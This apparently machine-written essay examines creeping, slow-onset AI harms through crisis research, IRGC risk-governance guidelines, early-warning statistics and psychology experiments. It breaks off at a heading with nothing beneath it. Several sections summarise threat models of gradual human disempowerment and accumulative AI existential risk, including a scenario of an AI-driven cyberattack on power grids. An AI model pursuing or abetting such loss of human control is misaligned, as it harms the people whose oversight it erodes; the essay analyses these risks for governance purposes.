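# Creeping Risks and the Psychology of Slow-Onset AI Harms

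## What a creeping risk is and which AI harms fit the description

A creeping risk is one whose harm builds gradually, without a clear threshold or triggering event. Disaster agencies have long distinguished such hazards from sudden ones. *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), a glossary from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset disasters, and earthquakes, flash floods, chemical explosions and transport accidents as sudden-onset ones. Investigators can establish when and where a plane crashed, count the dead and reconstruct what went wrong, but people may disagree about when a drought began, or whether it has begun at all. Slow hazards often go ignored until they have become emergencies, as the same office observes in *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*,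 even though their slowness leaves time to act.

Some researchers now describe AI harms in similar terms. Three come up repeatedly. Economic displacement is the loss of work and income to machines. Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's ability to form accurate beliefs, judge sources and reason for themselves. Loss of human agency means that people stop making their own decisions or that their decisions no longer matter much. It is unclear whether the public is unconcerned about these harms, and whether low concern would be a mistake. The answers to both questions depend on what "creeping" means.

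### Growth of the threat and attention to it

In crisis research, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Such a crisis is preceded by smaller "precursor events", receives varying political and public attention, and is inadequately addressed by the authorities.

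The definition combines two older ideas of what a crisis is. One is that a crisis exists only when people, especially those in charge, perceive an urgent threat. The other is that a crisis is a real process that can do serious damage, whatever anyone thinks of it. This leaves two variables to follow, the growth of the threat and the attention people pay to it, which can diverge for years. In the United States, AIDS had been killing people long before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. According to Boin and colleagues, the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after his death.

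They also use an earlier typology, which Boin drew up with Paul 't Hart, that sorts crises by how fast they begin and how fast they end:

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning crisis | Long-shadow crisis |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic crisis | Slow-burning or creeping crisis |

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a model of a fast-burning crisis. Climate change is the opposite, a slow-burning crisis, but it can still have outbursts such as forest fires. Once the authorities have dealt with a fire, attention may drop while the underlying process continues. It is also unclear who is responsible for a creeping crisis, because risk managers handle dangers that everyone agrees on, emergency teams handle emergencies, and a creeping crisis is neither.

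Boin and colleagues distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems like poverty or congested roads. A creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and it could still mobilise a whole society. The AI harms seem to fit this description. But the definition also includes a lack of attention as a key characteristic, which is a drawback for studying how people react to these harms. Calling AI job loss a creeping crisis partly assumes that people neglect it. The term "creeping risk" covers only how the harm develops, so whether people pay attention to it remains an open question.

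### Gilbert's four features and the three cues

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has offered one explanation for why attention might lag behind a growing threat. *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post on his Random House blog, reprints an answer he wrote for the Los Angeles Times after an editor asked him why global warming did not frighten people more. Gilbert replied that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

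Gilbert argues that people react most strongly to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and abrupt. People worry more about anthrax than about influenza, although by his figures anthrax kills almost nobody in a year and influenza kills a quarter to half a million. No society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry, and a danger expected in 2056 worries people less than one expected this afternoon. Gradual changes also attract less attention. Gilbert wrote that nobody would notice if the hum of a refrigerator rose in pitch over several weeks, and that Los Angeles residents tolerate traffic that would have made them revolt if it had arrived overnight.

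Gilbert wrote this as a newspaper essay and tests none of its claims, including the evolutionary story. The central comparison cannot show which of the four features matters, since terrorism has all of them and global warming has none. The four can hardly all be necessary, because an earthquake is immediate and abrupt and frightens people even though nobody intends it.

Gilbert's list is still a good source of hypotheses, and it can be reduced to three cues that may make a harm feel urgent: an event that can be dated, an agent who did it, and an identifiable victim. The event cue covers Gilbert's immediacy and abruptness, and the agent cue covers intention. Gilbert does not list victims as a feature, but he comes close when he writes that if global warming "took out an eye every now and then", the workplace-safety regulator would put a stop to it. Moral offence has no cue of its own here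 because outrage usually requires someone to blame and someone wronged. This leaves out cases like flag burning, one of Gilbert's own examples, which enrages people without injuring anyone. Experiments that vary the culprit and the victim separately are a better guide than the essay to how much each cue matters.

### One example of each harm

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes "systemic" AI harms, which emerge from the actions of many people and organisations, through diffuse changes in the world, rather than from any single agent or acute event. His examples include lower wages and higher unemployment. Systemic harms lack the event and agent cues by definition.

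Some of the clearest signs of economic displacement so far are in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined American payroll records covering millions of workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Employment had fallen about 11% in the exposed group since November 2022 and grown about 10% in the other, according to their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The economists trace the gap mainly to reduced hiring rather than to people leaving or losing jobs, and they call the pattern descriptive because it cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

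Reduced hiring is among the hardest economic harms to notice. A graduate who never gets an interview cannot tell whether AI eliminated the job, or when. A firm that closes a department and names AI as the reason would provide all three cues at once, so job displacement is a creeping risk only in some of its forms.

Epistemic degradation is harder to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. It cites a study of colonoscopy in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours was 6% lower after several months of doing the procedure with AI assistance, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. Patients whose tumours are missed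 are real victims, but doctors miss some tumours anyway, so nobody can identify the patients whose tumours a better-practised doctor would have caught. The loss appears only when someone compares detection rates. The study also measured one specialist skill, so it is at most suggestive about the public's ability to tell good information from bad.

The example for loss of agency comes from ordinary chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. In one pattern, users asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending, and apparently sent them. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it ("it wasn't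 me").

Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could rarely see what users did afterward. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed. Users gave these moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. People who like an exchange are unlikely to report it as harmful, and may not notice the harm themselves.

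### Fast capabilities, slow harms

A harm can creep even when the technology behind it advances quickly. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* cites results on SWE-Bench, a test of software-engineering problems, where AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The employment gap for young workers, which may be connected with this kind of progress, went from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. These are different quantities, so a ratio between them would be meaningless.

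In the polycrisis model, Bales explicitly assumes that AI rapidly grows more sophisticated while society changes slowly enough for people to engage with what is going on, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions. If the social changes came within days or hours, the harm would no longer be a creeping one. As long as the assumption holds, most of the events that can be dated are technological, such as the release of a new model. A person could follow every release closely without ever having an occasion to notice the harm.

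### How gradual disempowerment works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation in each. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote it before they co-wrote *Who's in Charge?*. It was also published as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper makes an argument about incentives and does not measure the process.

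Kulveit and colleagues begin with why these systems serve people as well as they do. Deliberate control, such as voting, striking and boycotting, is part of the reason. They think a bigger part is that the systems cannot run without people. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century.

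If AI does the work instead, that link weakens. Firms that delegate more to AI outcompete firms that insist on human oversight, so each has a reason to delegate a little further. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying an instruction. Governments have also needed people, including taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs them less, and the paper compares it to rentier states, which live on oil and tend to answer less to their citizens. Harmful cultural ideologies have been limited by their need for living human followers, but an ideology that AI systems produce and pass on would not have that limit.

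Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to rescue an unhealthy economy, for instance by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, and growth figures look excellent, but people's share of the decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

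The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible as sociology. Jedlička objects that the only feedback in such scenarios makes things worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and AI surveillance could suppress protest. That reply is strongest late in the process. Early on, people still have votes and wages and can strike, so the outcome depends on whether anything prompts them to use these powers in time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether slow harms can cause alarm.

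### Harms that creep for ever and harms that end in collapse

Gradual disempowerment does not have to end in sudden collapse, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow process that does. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the paper's decisive hypothesis, it takes the form of an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

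Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have been getting worse for years. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, a public that no longer trusts any source of information cannot coordinate, and riots and regional wars follow. A more resilient society might have survived the same blackout. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without wiping out humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a local shock can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that there would be no recovery.

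An accumulative risk thus creeps for most of its course and ends in an unmistakable event that comes too late to serve as a warning. A harm that creeps for ever never produces such an event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this kind of harm as an endpoint separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, in which people remain numerous and materially well off but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. The paper sets two conditions. People must have lost that influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. The second condition concerns the entire future, so no observation on a given day could confirm it. The paper also acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence count involves a value judgement.

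The course a particular harm will take is not obvious in advance. Skills might erode slowly and indefinitely, or the erosion might stop. Wages could instead follow a simplified path sketched by Kulveit and colleagues, in which they rise as automation advances and then collapse before it is complete. Anyone watching only wages would see good news until shortly before the collapse. Researchers call an abrupt change like this, after slow change in the underlying conditions, a critical transition.

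## The International Risk Governance Council on slow-developing catastrophes

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss organisation that advises governments and companies, began work in 2011 on what it calls slow-developing catastrophic risks, which are slow processes that may end in a critical transition. IRGC's *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences* describes such a risk as hard to discern at first, at least for non-experts, but says it may lead to a shift that causes many deaths or large financial losses. The term is narrower than creeping risk because it excludes harms that keep growing gradually without ever reaching such a shift.

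Len Fisher, a physicist at the University of Bristol, wrote up the first workshop in a concept note, *Preparing for Future Catastrophes* (2013). The Council dates that workshop to August 2011, but Fisher (2018), in *Global challenges*, places it in Venice in 2012. Under the note's framework, governments begin with scenarios of how resources, populations and politics might change. They then work out what kind of risk they face, who would gain or lose from a transition, and how the risk is likely to develop, before deciding whether and how to act. Fisher also points out that in politics these risks count as man-made, so people will believe that somebody caused them or should have seen them coming. A slow harm may therefore have no obvious culprit until it is too late.

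IRGC held a second workshop in Zurich in June 2013 on how scientists and policymakers could work together. A 2015 report by Anjali Nursimulu combined the results of both workshops with a review of the science. More than 40 experts contributed to IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), which widen the subject to risks that threaten a whole system rather than one part of it.

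Fisher's note called slow-developing catastrophes inevitable, and the guidelines describe them as often foreseeable but rarely avoidable. Yet one of the guidelines' own cases suggests that such catastrophes can be avoided. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even if complex systems are bound to suffer some collapses, a particular collapse may still be avoidable.

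### The ball and the cup

The guidelines explain critical transitions with a picture from the ecologist Marten Scheffer. A ball lies in a valley, with a second valley beyond a hill. The ball's position is the present state of the system, and the slopes are the forces that return it there after a disturbance. A large shock can knock the ball over the hill. Slow change in the underlying conditions can also flatten the valley until a slight push sends the ball into the next one. The ball may barely move while the valley flattens, so its position gives little warning of the transition.

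For entry-level jobs, the slopes would be the forces that revive hiring after a slump: firms need future managers, graduates accept lower starting pay, and universities change their courses. AI could weaken these forces without reducing graduate hiring in a good year.

A system may be unable to return to its original state. Soviet irrigation projects diverted the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea. The sea had been shrinking since the 1960s, and by 2007 it was a tenth of its original size. According to the IRGC guidelines, its ecosystem could not recover even once the cause was gone.

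### What early-warning signals can detect

A ball in a shallow valley rolls back slowly. Ecologists call this critical slowing down, and most statistical warning signals depend on it. The simplest model is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where x(t) is the system's distance from its equilibrium at time t, and the noise is a random shock with variance s². The number a equals exp(−k), where k is the recovery rate. It is the fraction of any disturbance that survives from one step to the next.

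The variance of x at the next step is a² times its current variance, plus s² from the new shock. If k stays constant for long enough, the variance V settles where V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1−a²).

| Recovery rate k | Fraction surviving, a | Variance of x | Steps for half the disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 s² | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 s² | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 s² | 6.9 |

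The shocks are the same size in every row, but the swings grow because the system takes longer to recover from each one. The number a is also the correlation between successive readings, so analysts look for both wider swings and readings that increasingly resemble the ones before. Variance alone can mislead, since shocks with almost five times the variance would produce the same rise while k stayed at 1. The variance rises slowly at first, by only about a third as the recovery rate halves from 1 to 0.5, and most of the increase comes near the end.

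*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) tested the theory on a real ecosystem. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, which is good evidence that they occur outside mathematical models. But the researchers knew which system they were destabilising and had an undisturbed lake to compare it with, and the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared.

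The guidelines advise caution about such signals. Large changes in the indicators often come only once a shift is unstoppable, and recovery can also slow before changes that are not catastrophic. A false alarm might lead policymakers to intervene in a way that causes the shift they feared. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) adds that variance may not rise before a transition, and that some kinds of sudden transition may give no warning. Fisher notes that in financial markets, a known warning sign stops being useful because traders start to profit from it.

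Detecting the signals also requires long records. The payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used would give 44 monthly readings between November 2022 and June 2026. An analyst could compare the two 22-month halves to test whether *a* had risen from 0.4 to 0.6, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.26, which is larger than the difference itself. Because the model describes fluctuations around an equilibrium, the analyst would also first have to remove the steady downward trend in young workers' employment, which is much easier to see than any warning signal.

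A warning must come earlier when the remedy takes longer to work. In the IRGC guidelines' example of a fishery, cutting the catch can avert a collapse in less than ten years, but restoring a damaged shoreline takes about four decades. A profession that stopped training juniors could start hiring them again within months, but they would need years to become experienced.

### Why people underestimate these risks

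The guidelines give four reasons why systemic risks get too little attention. People intuitively look for causes close to their effects in time and space. Everyone is responsible for a part of the system, and nobody has the authority to act on the whole. People learn by trial and error, but here the error keeps bringing benefits until the tipping point, when the damage may be too great to learn from. Each actor gains in the short run by leaving others to pay for prevention.

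All four could apply to entry-level jobs. A shortage of experienced staff in 2036 might result from hiring decisions made in 2026. No single firm is responsible for a profession's supply of trained people. A firm that hires fewer juniors may cut its costs and still get the work done, and it can hope to recruit people its competitors have trained.

Much of this explanation comes from the sociologist Ortwin Renn, whom the guidelines cite. In *Systemic Risks*, Renn (2016) argues that a threat such as climate change may go unnoticed because its effects are small and incremental, with no sign of when the system has crossed a threshold. Long causal chains are also hard to follow. Renn suggests that the financial crisis of 2008 may have contributed to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In this account, speculators moved into food, rice and corn prices rose, and poor countries went further into debt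 and stopped investing in health care. Renn says only that this link cannot be ruled out, so the example also shows how uncertain such chains are.

Risk researchers call it attenuation when a danger that experts consider serious attracts comparatively little public concern. The opposite is amplification, which Renn's article also illustrates, using the British outbreak of BSE, or mad cow disease, when people refused to eat British beef despite evidence that the danger to them was small.

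Renn offers no measurements of attention, and the guidelines rely on Renn, so the two sources amount to one argument. That argument also can't explain by itself why some systemic risks attract so much more concern than others. Climate change has distant causes, divided responsibility and many free riders, yet huge crowds have protested about it.

### The seven steps applied to entry-level jobs

The guidelines set out seven steps for an organisation that faces a systemic risk. A labour ministry worried about entry-level jobs might follow them like this:

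1. Explore the system and set its boundaries. The ministry would look for early signs in payroll data by age and occupation, and decide what else to include. Within one firm, hiring fewer juniors means lower costs. Across a profession, it also means fewer experienced people in ten years' time.
2. Develop scenarios. The guidelines ask for stories about possible futures, including unlikely ones, and not for probabilities. In one scenario, firms invent new junior roles and hiring recovers. In another, a recession stops junior hiring and it never restarts.
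3. Set goals and decide how much risk is tolerable. The ministry would have to say whether it wanted to protect jobs, incomes or training, and how far youth employment could fall before it acted.
4. Develop strategies with the others involved. Employers, unions and universities could help the system correct itself by publishing hiring figures for students. They could intervene early with subsidised apprenticeships, or prepare for a crisis with benefits that expand when youth unemployment jumps. Early intervention can backfire. Higher dykes, in the guidelines' example, make people feel safe enough to build behind them, which increases the losses when a dyke fails. A hiring subsidy might similarly encourage students to train for work that is disappearing.
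5. Address unexpected barriers and sudden shifts. Firms might refuse to share their hiring figures. If junior hiring were already collapsing, the ministry could start here and skip the exploratory steps.
6. Decide, test and implement. The guidelines favour policies that do well enough in several futures. The ministry could try its subsidy in one region first, much as Massachusetts tried a health-insurance exchange before the Affordable Care Act.
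7. Monitor, learn and adapt. The ministry would fix the date of a review in advance and change the policy if the evidence had changed. The guidelines call this planned adaptive governance. They concede that it makes life harder for industries planning long-term investments.

A coordinator, or "navigator", connects the steps and the people involved, but has no authority to settle conflicts between short-term and long-term goals. That remains the job of the organisation's leaders.

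The steps would help the ministry ask sensible questions, but they leave it to answer the hardest ones. Step 3 requires a limit but gives no way to choose it. The guidelines state that they do not dictate decisions and that users must adapt them to each case. Because almost any policy could come out of the process, it is hard to say what result would show that the process had failed.

The guidelines are also written for organisations. Their example closest to AI job loss is the taxi trade, which faces ride-hailing apps and automated cars. They predict that taxi companies will survive by adopting the same technology. A company can buy automated cars, but that doesn't help the drivers those cars replace.

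### Use by governments and in work on AI

The guidelines cite American air-quality standards, Dutch flood management and European drug licensing, which were already using planned reviews. These examples support that one element of the approach, but they are not trials of the seven steps. Six years after the guidelines, *Facing Global Risks* (2024), a report from the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), found that societies still lacked the capacity to understand, assess and respond to systemic risk, though some sectors, including finance, had begun to do so.

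Researchers have applied similar methods to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts gradual loss of control among six catastrophic AI risks and maps how each progresses from initial hazard to harm, to find places to intervene. This resembles the Council's first two steps. The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025), which covers global risks in general, separates slow stresses that wear down resilience from the fast events that trigger a crisis. Kasirzadeh's story of a weakened society and a cyberattack has the same two parts. Maps like these can suggest where to act, but they do not show that any threshold drawn on them exists.

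### Resilience and drift

Since warnings are unreliable, the Council relies mainly on resilience. The guidelines cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which defines resilience as the ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events. In the picture of the ball, resilience means a deeper and wider valley. Organisations can build it without forecasting the next shock, through spare capacity, different ways of doing the same task, and barriers that stop a failure from spreading. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Walmart sent 2,500 truckloads of goods in three weeks, helped by local managers who could act without asking permission.

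Making a system more resilient often makes it less efficient. Junior staff are partly spare capacity, and so are doctors who can still find tumours without AI. Both look wasteful to a manager whose AI system is working well.

Resilience is less useful against a harm that never arrives as a shock. In the picture of the ball in a valley, the valley can move sideways without becoming shallower. The ball moves with it and recovers from every disturbance as quickly as before, so neither variance nor correlation rises, even if the ball ends up far from where it began. People could lose skills or influence in this way. Their economy might recover well from each recession while they made a smaller and smaller share of its decisions.

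Nobody has established which AI harms have a tipping point. *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) treats global risks as complex networks in which a small change can have very large effects. Its table of network features lists tipping points for climate change but leaves those entries blank for political polarisation and economic inequality, which are closer to the slow AI harms. For unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, the table has a question mark over whether the whole system behaves in ways that its parts do not explain. A blank entry does not prove that inequality has no tipping point, but it gives a government nothing to watch for. The government would have to choose a limit itself, choose a number that shows how close that limit is, and commit in advance to a review.

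## Studies of why slow change fails to frighten

Renn and the IRGC guidelines argue that slow risks attract too little concern, but neither measured how people react to them. Psychologists have measured such reactions, though mostly to gambles, electric shocks and the weather.

Many of these studies distinguish two ways of judging danger. Experiential processing is fast and draws on feeling, association and personal experience. It makes people dislike a food they ate shortly before falling ill, even if something else caused the illness. Analytic processing is slow, has to be learned, and relies on statistics, rules and explicit reasoning. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber argues that the two usually work together, but that people tend to follow their feelings when the two conflict. People with phobias, for example,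 often avoid things they know are harmless. Weber thought climate change had produced the reverse problem, because the statistics were alarming but most people did not feel alarmed.

### What fear responds to

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people calculate a risk from how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, but their fear depends more on how vividly they can picture the outcome and how soon it will come.

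In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful electric shock. When the chance of losing the money rose from 1% to 99%, the amount they would pay rose from $1 to $18. For the same change in the chance of a shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. A 1% chance of a shock seems to have bothered people almost as much as a 99% chance.

Fear also grows as a threat gets closer. People who expected a shock in twelve minutes had lower heart rates than people who expected one in three or six. In another study, students could earn $1 by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine volunteered, and six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. These delays are far shorter than the decades over which people might lose skills or influence to AI, so applying the results takes some extrapolation.

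It is harder to show that fear changes what people do. Patients with damage to the front of the brain gamble recklessly and show no bodily signs of fear before a risky choice, but Loewenstein and colleagues concede that the damage could have impaired something else too. A second version of the joke study is better evidence. In groups of about 30 students each, only 6% of those who first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* volunteered, against 33% of the others. But more fear does not always lead people to protect themselves more. Visitors to a state fair who watched the most frightening of three films about lung cancer smoked less afterwards but were less willing to have an X-ray.

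People who do become worried may still do too little. Weber found that farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. Weber suggests that the first step relieves the worry. Worry about one risk may also reduce worry about others.

Delay affects deliberate choices too. People will give up a lot to have something now instead of in a year, but care much less whether it comes in five years or six. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, though Weber thinks the term mostly restates the behaviour without explaining it. People may discount this way because they think first of reasons to consume now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. When Weber and others asked people to list the reasons for waiting before the reasons for consuming now,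 the preference for immediate rewards became much weaker, so neglect of the future depends partly on how someone poses the question.

### Learning a risk from cards or from charts

Experience can make a risk feel smaller than it is. Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004), in *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, asked people to choose between two decks of cards. In one choice, every card in the first deck paid $9, while the second deck had 45 cards that paid $10 and five that paid nothing, for the same average.

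Some participants learned about the decks by turning over cards and putting them back, for as long as they liked, before drawing one card for real money. Others saw pie charts of the payoffs and their odds. Only 24% chose the sure $9 after sampling the cards, compared with 72% after seeing the charts. There were five such choices:

| Sure sum | Gamble | Took the sure sum after sampling | Took the sure sum after seeing the odds |
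|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

Weber explains the first two rows by recency weighting, which means that people give recent outcomes more weight than older ones. In a simple version, a person revises an estimate of the deck's value after every card:

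new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest card − old estimate)

Suppose that w is 0.3 and a run of wins has brought the estimate for the risky deck to $10. A card worth nothing cuts it to $7. Four winning cards in a row then raise it to $7.90, $8.53, $8.97 and $9.28, which makes the gamble look better than the sure $9. The chance that any four cards are all winners is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so a person who stops at an arbitrary moment will prefer the gamble about two times in three. Someone who has just drawn a zero will strongly prefer the sure sum.

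The estimate still averages about $9 over many draws. The rare loss has too little influence most of the time and too much just after it happens. The same pattern would make people complacent about floods for years and then very frightened after one. It could also apply to AI errors. If an assistant makes a serious mistake once in 200 answers, a user has a 61% chance of seeing none in 100 answers.

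Recency may not be the main reason for the gap, however. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between learning from experience and learning from a description was robust, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Its largest cause was that people sampled too little. Anyone who turns over seven cards from the risky deck has a 48% chance of never seeing a zero. Recent cards carried extra weight only when people could decide for themselves when to stop. This may be because they stopped when the latest cards seemed to settle the matter, not because they had forgotten the earlier ones.

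The gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error, so small samples do not fully explain it either. Rare events do not explain all the differences in the table, since one of the largest was in the choice between $1 and an even chance of $2, where neither outcome is rare.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If users underestimate AI errors because each has seen too few, pooling their reports could help. It would help less if they gave a serious error little weight a few weeks after reading about it.

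Experience is sometimes the better guide, so low concern among people with plenty of it isn't always a mistake. Parents who read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 may decide against it, while doctors who remember thousands of uneventful vaccinations tend to recommend it. Weber notes that doctors also have public health to consider, so experience explains only part of the difference.

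Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience* that most laboratory work on learning from experience uses simplified tasks like these, with two options and numerical payoffs. The decks also stay the same throughout. A creeping risk is more like a deck whose cards each pay slightly less than the last, and people will notice the decline only if they compare recent cards with much older ones.

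### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

In a shifting baseline, people's sense of what is normal drifts towards what they have recently experienced. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how fast this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million Twitter users wrote in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to find those about weather. They then compared counties and times of year whose temperatures had moved by different amounts from their 1981–1990 averages.

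People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but they got used to it. In the coldest quarter of the data, people no longer posted more about unusually cold weeks once their county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. They judged what was normal by temperatures from two to eight years earlier, especially those from two to four years earlier. People seemed to get used to hot, humid weather even faster, though those estimates were less precise.

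People might stop remarking on the weather for two reasons. They may have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, so that it no longer bothers them much. Or they may have normalised it, meaning they expect it but suffer as much as before. To find out which, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Mood was worse in unusually cold weeks during cold seasons and in unusually hot weeks when it was humid. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered, but it was still worse after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after they had stopped remarking on the temperature.

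This is good evidence of normalisation in mood, but weather affects people in other ways too. Air conditioning could prevent many heat deaths and still leave people irritable outdoors. People who post less about the heat may also be no less worried about the climate. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that counties' belief in climate change was related to how unusual temperatures were compared with the recent baseline. They say the link needs more study.

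A moving baseline can hide a large change. If temperatures rise steadily, today will seem warmer than the baseline by the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the weather people compare it with. If the rise is 0.05°C a year and the average age is four years, today will seem 0.2°C warmer than the baseline after ten years of warming and also after fifty, when the total rise is 2.5°C. Moore and colleagues did a more realistic version of this calculation with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. Americans would experience large warming over the century, yet the weather would seem cooler than normal in an average of 26% of years.

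By the same arithmetic, a shifting baseline does not hide fast changes. The 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers in occupations exposed to AI opened in less than four years. If people judged the job market against conditions two to eight years earlier, as they do the weather, most of that gap would still look abnormal to anyone who saw the figures. A loss of skill spread over a generation would be much easier to miss.

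### Experiments on gradual dishonesty

If people judge things against the recent past, they might also accept misconduct more easily when it grows gradually. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested this with photographs of a jar of pennies. In the first study, 76 participants, mostly students, approved or rejected estimates of how much money the jar held. The true amount was always about $10. Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better. The computer checked one time in ten, and participants lost $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%.

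Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The others saw estimates that climbed by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that had seen a jump approved 24%.

This design is close to an ideal test of whether slowness itself matters, because the two groups ended up with identical estimates and differed only in how they reached them. But in February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record how they obtained the data for joint papers, that a direct replication of one of the studies had failed to confirm the original finding. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, no longer stands by the paper's claims and says he has no data from which to reproduce them.

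Failed replications are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and confirmed 151 of them, or 55%. A single experiment of this kind is therefore weak evidence, even when nobody has found a flaw in it.

Other researchers have studied people's own dishonesty, with conflicting results. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities started small and grew. PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) reports the opposite in four studies of bribery, where people were more likely to pay a bribe if the chance came suddenly than if they approached it in steps. Neither result shows that gradual change escapes notice, because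 people who cheat or bribe may know what they are doing.

### Doubts about the two systems and the boiling frog

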